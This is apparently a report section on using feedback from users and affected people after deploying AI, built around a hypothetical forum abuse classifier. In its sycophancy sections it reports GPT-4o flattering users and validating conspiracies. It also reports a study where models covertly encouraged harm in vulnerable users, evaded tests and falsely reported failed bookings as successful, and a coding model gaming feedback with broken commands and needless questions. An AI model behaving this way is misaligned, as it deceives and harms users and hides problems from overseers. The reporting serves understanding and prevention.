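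On the forum, simulated annotators can help choose comments and try out draft guidelines. The team should still use people's own answers for the final test and for any claim about what targets of abuse think.

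## Collecting and using feedback after release

A test on 1,000 labelled comments covers only the kinds of abuse that the forum's team thought to include. After release, posters invent new insults and make threats unlike any in the classifier's training data. The company learns about these mainly from the people involved. Engineers have little established practice to follow here, and *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring systems after release.

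### From a report to a change

Suppose the councillor reports a comment that names her street, which the classifier had scored as harmless. The company can then take six steps:

1. Save the report with the comment, its thread, its score and the version of the model, because engineers can't reproduce the error without them.
2. Have a moderator read the report the same day, deal with the threat, and sort the report by type of problem.
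3. Search for similar comments that the classifier missed, to see whether this was a single mistake or part of a pattern.
4. Have a named person decide whether to change the labelling rule, the model, the threshold or nothing, and record the reason.
5. Test any change on old comments before releasing it, including comments that the current version handles correctly.
6. Tell the councillor what happened to the comment and, later, whether the classifier will change.

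A company can answer every complaint without looking for patterns across them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare two US reporting systems in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that followed from the complaints as a whole. By contrast, officials who run the vaccine reporting system VAERS look for side effects that people report unusually often. Its reports helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. Dai and colleagues think breaking the reports down by demographic group would have confirmed this sooner.

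The forum's team should therefore sort reports by who was attacked as well as by type of abuse, and decide in advance what triggers an investigation. One credible threat is enough, but for milder problems the team might wait for an unusual rise in reports. If it checks 20 categories every week at the 0.05 level, it will get about one false alarm a week, so it should read the comments behind a rise before changing the model.

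### What each kind of feedback can show

| Feedback | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | A sudden change after an update | The reason, and errors the user didn't notice |
| Free text | Problems nobody had listed | People who lack the time or words to explain |
| Edits to an output | Which part was wrong, and what the user wanted instead | Errors that users leave in place |
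| Behaviour, such as repeating a question or leaving | Trouble among people who never fill in forms | Whether someone left satisfied or gave up |
| Complaints and appeals | Serious harm to individuals | People who don't know that a decision affected them |
| Audits led by users | Patterns that the company did not look for | Problems that appear only in one person's account |

Different sources of feedback work best together. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected doctors' comments on an AI tool that writes up appointments, along with their edits to its text. An edit shows that a doctor changed a dose, and in a comment the doctor can explain that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital can't change the product, but it can warn its doctors and press the vendor for a correction.

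In a user-led audit, people deliberately test a system or pool their records of it. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. Ride-hailing drivers had more success with FairFare, a tool that combines their pay records. According to Dai and colleagues, its figures helped drivers organise and directly influenced legislation. Companies also sometimes change their systems after bad publicity. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that vendors improved their face-analysis systems after a public audit identified disparities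 in them.

Companies that want users to audit their products often recruit them on crowdworking platforms, but this approach may not produce the best results, according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026). Audits also work less well for products that adapt to each user, because a tester with a new account may never see the answers that harmed somebody else. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss such harms.

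### How the form affects what people report

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study feedback forms. They inspected 40 products that generate text or images and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They compared the other 32 on 16 dimensions, such as where the feedback button appears and whether users can withdraw a comment. Then 24 eBay experts, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each scored three products against 11 rules of thumb for usable design. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it to report an imagined problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer.

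Some products hid the feedback button until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Others had different forms on phones and computers, or no form on phones. The lists of reasons users could choose for their feedback included puzzling entries such as "Being lazy", and sometimes left out bias and harm or put them in a submenu. Most products did not explain who would see the feedback or what other data the company would collect with it. In the prototype test, people readily used the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful answer, but some people with a more serious problem thought the buttons were only for voting and looked for another way to report it.

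Frik and colleagues recommend placing visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". Clicking either button should open a form where users can select several of six to eight reasons and add comments, all of it optional. The reasons should describe harm in everyday language, because people who tested the prototype doubted they could judge what was a legal or privacy violation. The researchers also recommend a separate "Report a problem" link for serious cases, a few seconds to withdraw feedback, and a page specifically about what happens to feedback.

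These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is limited. All 13 testers were eBay users, aged 36 to 70. eBay funded the academic researchers, employs two of the four authors and edited the paper to protect confidential information. But the academics ran the user tests themselves. The study examined how people use a form and did not measure whether their feedback improves a product.

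A clearer form may still limit what people can influence. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of them young men and many of them recruited because they had given feedback. Thumbs up or down was the most common kind of feedback, used by 76%, while 29% had written comments. Those who wrote comments chose social or ethical concerns least often when picking their main reason from a list. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the form encourages comments on performance, because each person rates one answer alone and can't discuss it with other users or revise the feedback later. The survey can't confirm this, since it didn't compare ChatGPT's form with a different one, and many people may care more about bugs. But the form does exclude anyone who doesn't use ChatGPT.

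Of the 152 people who had written comments, only 11% had heard back from OpenAI, and most of those were satisfied. Frik and colleagues advise companies not to promise a personal reply. That is reasonable for a thumbs-down on a product description, but the forum should reply to anyone who reports a threat or appeals a removal. For ordinary comments, it could publish a monthly list of common problems and what it did about each, and discuss the list with its panels of posters and targets. That would also let users question the system's purpose, which they can't do by rating one output at a time.

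### Correcting for who responds

People who leave feedback are rarely typical of all users. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a week and 10% of them go badly. If 4% of unhappy users and 1% of happy ones respond, the company gets 40 negative reports from the 1,000 bad conversations and 90 positive reports from the 9,000 good ones. Negative reports are then 40 of 130, or about 31%, which is three times the true failure rate. In general:

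share of negative reports = π rᵤ / (π rᵤ + (1 − π) rₕ)

Here π is the share of conversations that go badly, and rᵤ and rₕ are the response rates of unhappy and happy users. The company sees only the result, which would also be 31% if the chatbot failed in 31% of conversations and all users were equally likely to respond.

A random follow-up survey can separate these possibilities. The company picks 1,000 conversations at random, whether or not the user left feedback, and asks each user how it went. If all of them answer and 100 say it went badly, the estimated failure rate is 10%, give or take about two percentage points. The company can then work out that 40 out of 1,000 unhappy users left feedback, compared with 90 out of 9,000 happy ones. Suppose it gets 60 negative and 85 positive reports the next week. Dividing by the response rates gives 60 / 0.04 = 1,500 bad conversations and 85 /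 0.01 = 8,500 good ones. The failure rate has therefore risen from 10% to 15%, well below the 41% of reports that were negative.

Many people ignore surveys. If 60% of unhappy users and 40% of happy users answered this one, the estimated share of unhappy users would be 14% instead of 10%. That is much closer than 31% but still too high, so the company should keep the survey short and send reminders. It also has to repeat the survey periodically, because response rates can change when it redesigns the form or the product is in the news. Response rates can also differ between groups, so a group that sends few reports may have few problems or may have given up on reporting them.

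A survey can't reveal errors that users didn't notice. On the forum, moderators see the comments that the classifier flags, so they correct its false alarms much more often than its misses. The team should also have them read a random sample of unflagged comments. If one unflagged comment in 1,000 is a threat, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The team should therefore sample extra comments from just below the flagging threshold and give them less weight when it estimates the overall rate.

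### When approval becomes the goal

Training a model on user ratings can make it sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear even when they are wrong. A rating records whether someone liked an answer, and users usually give it straight away. A user may be pleased to hear that a business plan is sound and discover a year later that it wasn't. Developers are tempted to train on ratings as well as read them because ratings cost nothing and come from the people who use the product.

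A slight preference among users is enough to make a model sycophantic. Suppose users approve of 55% of the answers that agree with a mistaken belief and 50% of the answers that correct it. A model that always agrees would get the most approval, so training for approval alone pushes the model towards agreeing every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. The paper proposes subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing, so that the training result otherwise changes as little as possible.

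Real preference data contain only a weak bias of this kind on average. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%, a gap of about nine percentage points. But the gap was 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. For similar claims in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the gap was −2 points, so these annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

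The datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that users are worse judges than annotators, but it does suggest checking user votes by type of claim before training on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting the data so that rewards for agreement aren't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. Their grader accounts for whether the user's claim is valid, and it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. A developer who penalises agreement needs a similar check, or the model may learn to contradict people who are right.

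### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not separate the effects of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

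The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests before release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the positive response from users. The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so relied on much the same approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

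By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Feedback had contributed to the problem, but it also helped expose it when users posted examples on Twitter of the model validating conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues think likes and retweets served as an informal count of reports.

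Less shareable problems may not get the same attention. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They acknowledge that this problem was harder to fix, but suspect that individual stories also put less pressure on the company than many similar posts would.

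OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates.

### Models that treat some users differently

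The GPT-4o update affected so many people that they noticed it within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on feedback could cause harm that is much harder to notice. The researchers repeatedly trained small language models on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users wanted emotional support, a booking, advice on a risky choice or an answer to a political question. When users rated harmful answers positively, models that already had safety training learned to give such answers within a few rounds.

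In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no change from before the training.

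The researchers tried to prevent this behaviour, with limited success. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data often helped, but it could lead to subtler manipulation. For example, the booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it tried to talk users out of booking instead.

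No real people took part, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward harm. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real users would give them.

Some companies already train models on users' reactions. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses them to retrain its model about every five hours and tests each new version before releasing it. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, users kept the assistant's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so an edit they keep is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. There is no equally quick way to check whether emotional support helped someone.

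### Reports from people who don't use the product

The councillor and other affected non-users need a separate way to report harm. Dai and colleagues propose that reporting systems can also accept reports from people close to users and from others affected by an AI tool, such as patients whose doctors use one. These people may not know that software was involved, so the forum's public form should ask what happened without expecting them to work out whether the classifier was at fault.

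The forum's plan already includes a form that works without an account and someone to read the reports. People should also be able to find the form through a search engine. It should have space for a link or a copied comment, and for describing a pattern that developed over several weeks. A relative, an assistant or a charity should be able to report on someone's behalf. The company should give every reporter a reference number, keep their identity from the person who posted the content, and explain whom to contact if they are in immediate danger.

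A company that runs its own reporting system can check its records and correct the product, but it can also withhold embarrassing results. An outside organisation is free to publish what it finds, though it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a once-praised browser extension for auditing Uber that no longer exists. Public incident databases are another option, but they mostly collect news events about many different systems, so they can't show how often one classifier misses threats. The charity that supports targets of abuse could keep copies of the reports it files and compare them with the company's published figures.

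People can also misuse a reporting system. For example, a group might report every comment that defends the councillor. Moderators should apply the same written rule to a comment whether one person or 500 reported it. A surge in reports can move a comment up the queue, but it is not evidence that the comment is abusive.

### What may go into training

The forum can safely train on feedback only after someone has checked it against the written rule. The team could use these rules:

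- Comments from reports and appeals may go into the training data once moderators or annotators have relabelled them.
- Edits may go in if someone has checked them against a reliable source or if, as with code, they pass a test.
- Ratings, survey answers and the number of reports should only prompt an investigation.
- Time spent on the site and return visits should not become training goals, because people may also stay to argue or to watch for threats.
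- Harm reports may go in only if the person agrees and the team removes identifying details.

Even correct labels can distort training if most of them correct the same kind of mistake. Posters know when the forum has removed their comments, but targets may never see a threat that the classifier missed. Suppose moderators uphold 300 appeals in a month and confirm 20 missed threats. Adding all 320 comments to the training data would mainly teach the classifier to flag less, whichever mistake is actually more common. The team should also add labelled comments from the random sample and weight the data to reflect how common each kind of mistake is.

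A chatbot developer that still wants to train on user ratings should limit their weight in the reward and leave out conversations about health, self-harm and other subjects on which users may be vulnerable. Before each release, it should test whether the model agrees with false claims more often than the previous version did. It should repeat the test with simulated users who seem dependent or easily persuaded and report those results separately, because an average over all users could hide a change that affects only a few. Someone also needs the authority to stop a release when testers are uneasy but the ratings are good, and the previous version should be ready to restore.

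## Making involvement a routine part of development

A committed engineer can get the forum's plan through one release, but the plan may lapse if she changes jobs or if managers bring a deadline forward. For the plan to last, the company has to build it into its ordinary schedule, budget and records, which few companies seem to have done.

### What companies do now

Kallina and colleagues compared what official guidance recommends with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil-society groups. Twenty-six of the organisations saw involvement as a way to redistribute decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system that each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

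Of the 130 practitioners surveyed, 58% had involved typical end users. Only 4% (about five people) had involved the general public, though 28% (about 36) said their system affected it. Another group, affected non-users, had been involved by 11%, though 32% said their system affected such people. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. So few had involved non-users or the public that the test could have missed a moderate difference, but most practitioners whose systems affected these groups had not involved them.

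The practitioners' reasons for involving people help explain this. The most common was to understand people's needs (58%), and many wanted to improve usability (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which companies usually do after deciding what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's objective with users or affected non-users, though three had asked outsiders to check an objective managers had already set.

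These figures may make the industry look better than it is. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about the subject. Most respondents were men in the UK. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, which has no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers had to rely partly on what people said about their own jobs.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging trend in a larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They analysed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The early studies mostly describe individuals who pushed for fairness checks on their own initiative. Since 2023, studies have increasingly found dedicated jobs, oversight committees and standard procedures. Companies also ask users to test systems for harmful behaviour,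 which they rarely did before 2022.

However, users still usually become involved only after engineers have finished the core features, and often through user-experience researchers. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. New job titles may therefore have changed less than they suggest. In the practitioner survey, only 14% said that an "ethics owner" helped decide whom to involve, while 44% named the developers and 35% the top executives.

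Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are unflattering to large companies. A more important limitation is that 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review is good evidence of what practitioners experience but can't establish which procedures work. Most of the studies also predate the wide use of generative AI or don't focus on it.

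### What gets in the way

Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that stakeholders' wishes could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers were interested only in the possible bad press. Seven said that the results could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One said, "People are managing egos and careers." Another described pressure to get the answers managers wanted.

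Even willing managers may not have set aside the money or time. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which teams tried to bring outside experts into model testing and failed because the budget was too small and the timetables didn't match. Staff who check for bias often have to work to deadlines set by the product team, and some say they have time only for a superficial test. Start-ups find this hardest, because they have fewer staff and may be struggling to survive.

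Annotation firms add another barrier by standing between annotators and engineers. An annotator who notices that a guideline is biased often has no way to tell the people who wrote it. A company that builds on another company's model is even further removed, because it may not know who labelled the original data or what instructions they had. One study in the review uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can no longer see who made which decision.

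Finally, the work may not be anyone's responsibility. The forum's engineers might assume that the legal team is handling the councillor's complaint, while the lawyers assume it is a technical fault. Some companies have set up review boards to deal with such questions, but the boards often lack clear authority or money.

### When speed and confidentiality limit consultation

Companies also have good reasons for consulting less than the guidance recommends. A business that updates its model every few hours can't assemble a panel before each update. Every study of healthcare AI in the review by Deng and colleagues found that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. Managers are reluctant to show outsiders an unfinished feature without safeguards, and restrictions on collecting demographic data make it harder to recruit people from particular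 groups.

These constraints usually affect how a company consults people more than whether it can. If updates are too frequent to discuss one by one, a panel can agree limits within which engineers are free to act. The forum's engineers might retrain the classifier every day, provided the definition of abuse stays the same and the queue stays below the maximum agreed with moderators. Confidentiality is also manageable, because targets of abuse can discuss a written rule and invented comments without seeing code or private messages. The company could ask them to keep an unreleased feature secret until launch, as long as they are free to criticise it afterwards.

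The case for speed is strongest in an emergency. If a campaign against the councillor starts tonight, engineers should adjust the filter at once and consult the panel afterwards. The case is much weaker for decisions about what to build, which managers often discuss for months.

### An owner, a budget and checkpoints

Deng and colleagues recommend that companies name who is responsible, give them staff and a way to escalate concerns, and build the work into existing reviews. The forum's company could make one person responsible, with the power to delay a release by up to two weeks if the team has skipped a checkpoint or ignored a group's decision. Only the chief executive could overrule this person, and would have to do so in writing, with a copy to the affected panel. The person responsible should not report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

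This power doesn't replace the groups' own powers. If the targets' panel vetoes a definition of abuse, the owner can't overrule the veto and must make sure the team doesn't release a classifier trained on that definition.

The budget should have a separate line for involvement, which managers approve together with the schedule. It should cover participants' time, travel and childcare, partner organisations' staff, interpreters and at least one unplanned meeting. If the money comes out of the labelling budget, engineers will be tempted to spend it on more data instead of hearing from people.

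Mushkani and colleagues propose checkpoints throughout development, with questions for each phase. When the team defines the problem, it asks how participants' views will change the original problem statement. Before release, it asks how long the model will remain valid and what would make the team withdraw or redesign it. Nobody has yet tested the complete scheme in a working project, so its benefits and drawbacks are unknown. The forum's team can keep the extra work small by adding such questions to reviews it already holds, including those for approving the data order and the launch.

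### A log of findings and decisions

At each checkpoint, the team records what participants said and what happened as a result. It should also record the plan it had before asking them. Otherwise it could count a decision it had already made as evidence that it had listened.

| Finding | Plan before the meeting | Decision and reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets: naming a street can be a threat even without an insult | Show annotators each comment alone | Changed: annotators see the thread, because the comment may depend on it | Engineers and annotators |
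| Posters: warn people before removing a comment | Remove it as soon as a moderator confirms a breach | Declined for threats, which would stay visible during the warning | Head of moderation |
| Moderators: the queue peaks after council meetings | Same staffing every evening | Deferred to the staffing review on 1 March | Head of moderation |

The owner sends each group its part of the log so that people can correct any finding the team has misunderstood. "We should take threats more seriously" is too vague to be a finding, because almost any later decision could seem to satisfy it. Each deferred finding needs a date, or the team may never answer it.

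The company should keep participants' names out of the log and leave details that identify them out of the published version. It can also withhold information that would help people evade the filter. It should still publish how many findings it declined and its main reasons.

### Documenting who labelled the data

The next team to use the forum's dataset may never meet the people who labelled it. A datasheet, a standard description of how a dataset was made, can tell the team what it needs to know. According to Deng and colleagues, more companies now use datasheets and similar documents, and some count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. But standards differ between teams, it is often unclear who should write the documents, and frequent updates soon make them outdated.

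To avoid this, the forum's team could attach a datasheet to each version of the dataset and prevent anyone from training a model on a version without one. It should contain:

- The number of annotators, how the firm recruited them, and their relevant experience, including how many have received threats.
- Their hourly pay, the time they had per comment, and the version of the guidelines they followed.
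- The number of comments, the number of annotators per comment, the share of "unsure" answers, and how often people repeated their own earlier answer.
- Agreement within and between groups, with the share of comments that each group flagged.
- Which labels the team discarded, why, and how it turned the rest into a training target.
- What the annotators agreed to, who can see individual answers, and when the company will delete them.

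One agreement score for the whole dataset is not enough, because it would hide any difference between people who have received threats and everyone else. The company should keep detailed figures on small groups internal, since those figures might identify someone.

### Contracts and renewed consultation

Besides covering pay, suspension and the right to discuss the work, the annotation contract has to guarantee the records and contacts that the rest of the procedure depends on. The firm should deliver every individual label with the annotator's persistent anonymous number, the date and the guideline version. Annotators should be able to send questions to the forum's engineers without a supervisor's approval. The firm should give notice before it replaces a large part of the workforce or passes work to a subcontractor, and the same terms should bind the subcontractor.

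If the company buys a ready-made model, it should ask the supplier who labelled the data and under what instructions. The supplier may refuse to disclose some details, but it can at least allow tests and give notice of updates. Notice matters because an update could change which comments the classifier flags even though the forum's own engineers had changed nothing.

The company should also agree in advance which events trigger a new consultation:

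- The classifier gets a new use, such as removing comments automatically or passing them to the police.
- The forum opens in another country or adds a language.
- A change would alter the number of flagged comments by more than 10%.
- Reports from one group rise unusually, or a random check finds that the model misses more threats than before.
- The company replaces the underlying model or most of the annotators.

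For each trigger, the plan specifies which group to consult and whether the current version stays in use during the consultation. A new use should wait for the consultation. A rise in missed threats may need an immediate fix, followed by the consultation.

### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess risks, document their data and, in some cases, inform people, but it contains no general duty to consult the people a system affects. Most of these requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and safety components of products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The requirements fall mainly on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work.

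The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) can presume it meets the duties that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

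| Rule | What it covers | Applies from | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Helping staff to understand AI and the people on whom they will use it | Already applies | Duty, with no fixed level of knowledge |
| Article 4a | Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Already applies | Permission, under strict conditions |
| Articles 9, 10, 11 and 17 | Managing risks, checking data for bias, documenting the system, managing quality | December 2027 or August 2028 | Duty for providers of high-risk systems |
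| Article 25(4) | A written agreement with suppliers about information and technical access | December 2027 or August 2028 | Duty for providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers |
| Article 26(7) | Telling workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | December 2027 or August 2028 | Duty for employers |
| Article 27 | Assessing the effects on people's fundamental rights | December 2027 | Duty for public bodies and some private deployers |
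| Article 95 | Involving stakeholders in design | Already applies | Encouragement |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Collecting and using outside feedback | Available since 2023 | Voluntary |

Article 27 is the most important of these rules for the public sector. Before a city uses a high-risk system to decide who gets a benefit, it must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. The city may ask those groups for their views, but the article doesn't require it to. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

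The Act's direct support for participation is weaker. Article 95 promotes voluntary codes of conduct that include stakeholders' participation in design (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recital 165, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also describes such measures as voluntary and gives trade unions, consumer organisations and civil-society groups as examples of whom to involve (text at the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

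Article 4a matters to any team that records its annotators' ethnicity, religion or political views to check for bias. A company that relies on it must show that less sensitive data would not be enough. It must also protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Publishing a dataset with each annotator's ethnicity would break these conditions, so the company would need another legal basis, such as the annotators' explicit consent.

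The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It recommends that organisations collect feedback from people outside the development team, use it in the design, and let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against results. Deng and colleagues found studies in which practitioners had built the framework into their companies' procedures. It can therefore help an employee argue for a budget, but ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

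The forum's classifier probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list comment moderation. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, affects it more directly. If the forum serves people in the EU, it must already let anyone, including a councillor without an account, report content they consider illegal, and it must generally give posters a reason when it removes their comments. The targets' veto and the moderators' agreement go beyond these duties, so the company has to protect them in its own rules.

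Legal duties can get managers' attention. In the practitioner survey, the 28% who involved people to meet legal requirements ranked this as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed its objective with affected communities. But a duty can also produce paperwork that changes nothing. Deng and colleagues point out that after the US introduced anti-discrimination law, employers set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the employers' practices had stayed the same. A rule that requires companies to show what they did about each risk would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than one that requires them only to show that a meeting took place.

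### One release on the forum

Suppose the forum's team plans a new version of the classifier for release in week 12. It hires 20 annotators to apply the written rule, and 40 other people to say which comments they personally find abusive. The plan fits on one page:

| When and at which review | Who takes part | Paid hours | Labels bought | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2, problem brief | 10 targets of abuse, 6 affected non-users with a charity, 6 moderators | 54 | None | The targets don't veto the definition, moderators agree the maximum queue, and people without accounts can report abuse |
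| Week 3, guideline review | 20 annotators in training, 12 of them in the pilot | 64 | 1,200 | Annotators and engineers approve the instructions |
| Weeks 4–9, data review | 20 annotators and the 40 others | 660 | 26,000 | The datasheet is complete |
| Week 10, prototype review | 100 randomly drawn posters | 200 | None | The posters set the appeal rules |
| Week 11, test review | 10 targets | 20 | None | The team has answered every finding about missed threats |
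| Week 12, launch review | Owner and managers | Staff time | None | The owner confirms that the team has met the earlier conditions |
| Week 16, review after release | The same people as in weeks 1–2 | 54 | None | The team keeps, changes or withdraws the new version |

Of the 26,000 labels, 15,000 are for training the model, with five annotators labelling each of 3,000 comments. Another 5,000 are for the main test and 5,000 for the test of personal opinions. The remaining 1,000 come from showing annotators some comments again after two weeks. At 50 labels an hour, all 27,200 labels take 544 hours. Training, briefings and the annotators' weekly discussion take another 180 hours, and the consultations take 328, including 20 for the charity's staff.

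That makes 1,052 paid hours. The moderators are already on the payroll, so the company has to budget for the other 1,028. At $25 an hour, those hours cost $25,700, before the annotation firm's fee. Another $4,300 for travel, childcare and an unplanned meeting brings the budget to $30,000. The owner also spends about one day a week on the plan. Most of the outside hours go to labelling, which the company would pay for anyway, so cutting the consultations would save less than it might seem.

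The team reports three indicators four weeks after release:

1. **The share of findings that changed a decision.** If the log has 24 findings and nine changed the team's plan, the share is 38%. The team also reports how many of the nine affected the definition of abuse, the queue or the appeal rules, because it could raise the share by asking about button colours.
2. **The share of participants who say the log records their point correctly.** The owner asks everyone who contributed a finding, including those whose suggestion the team declined. This checks the team's account of what people said, not whether they got what they wanted.
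3. **The share of known threats that the classifier misses.** The team runs the old and new versions on the same 200 confirmed threats, none of which it used in training, and reports threats against people without accounts separately. If the old version missed 60 and the new one misses 40, the share has fallen from 30% to 20%.

The last indicator can't show that consultation caused the improvement, since the team also bought more labels. The company shouldn't set a target for the first indicator, because a target of 50%, for example, would encourage the team to accept easy suggestions and leave difficult ones out of the log. But if no finding changes a decision in two consecutive releases, the owner should find out whether the team is consulting people too late or has already decided what to do.
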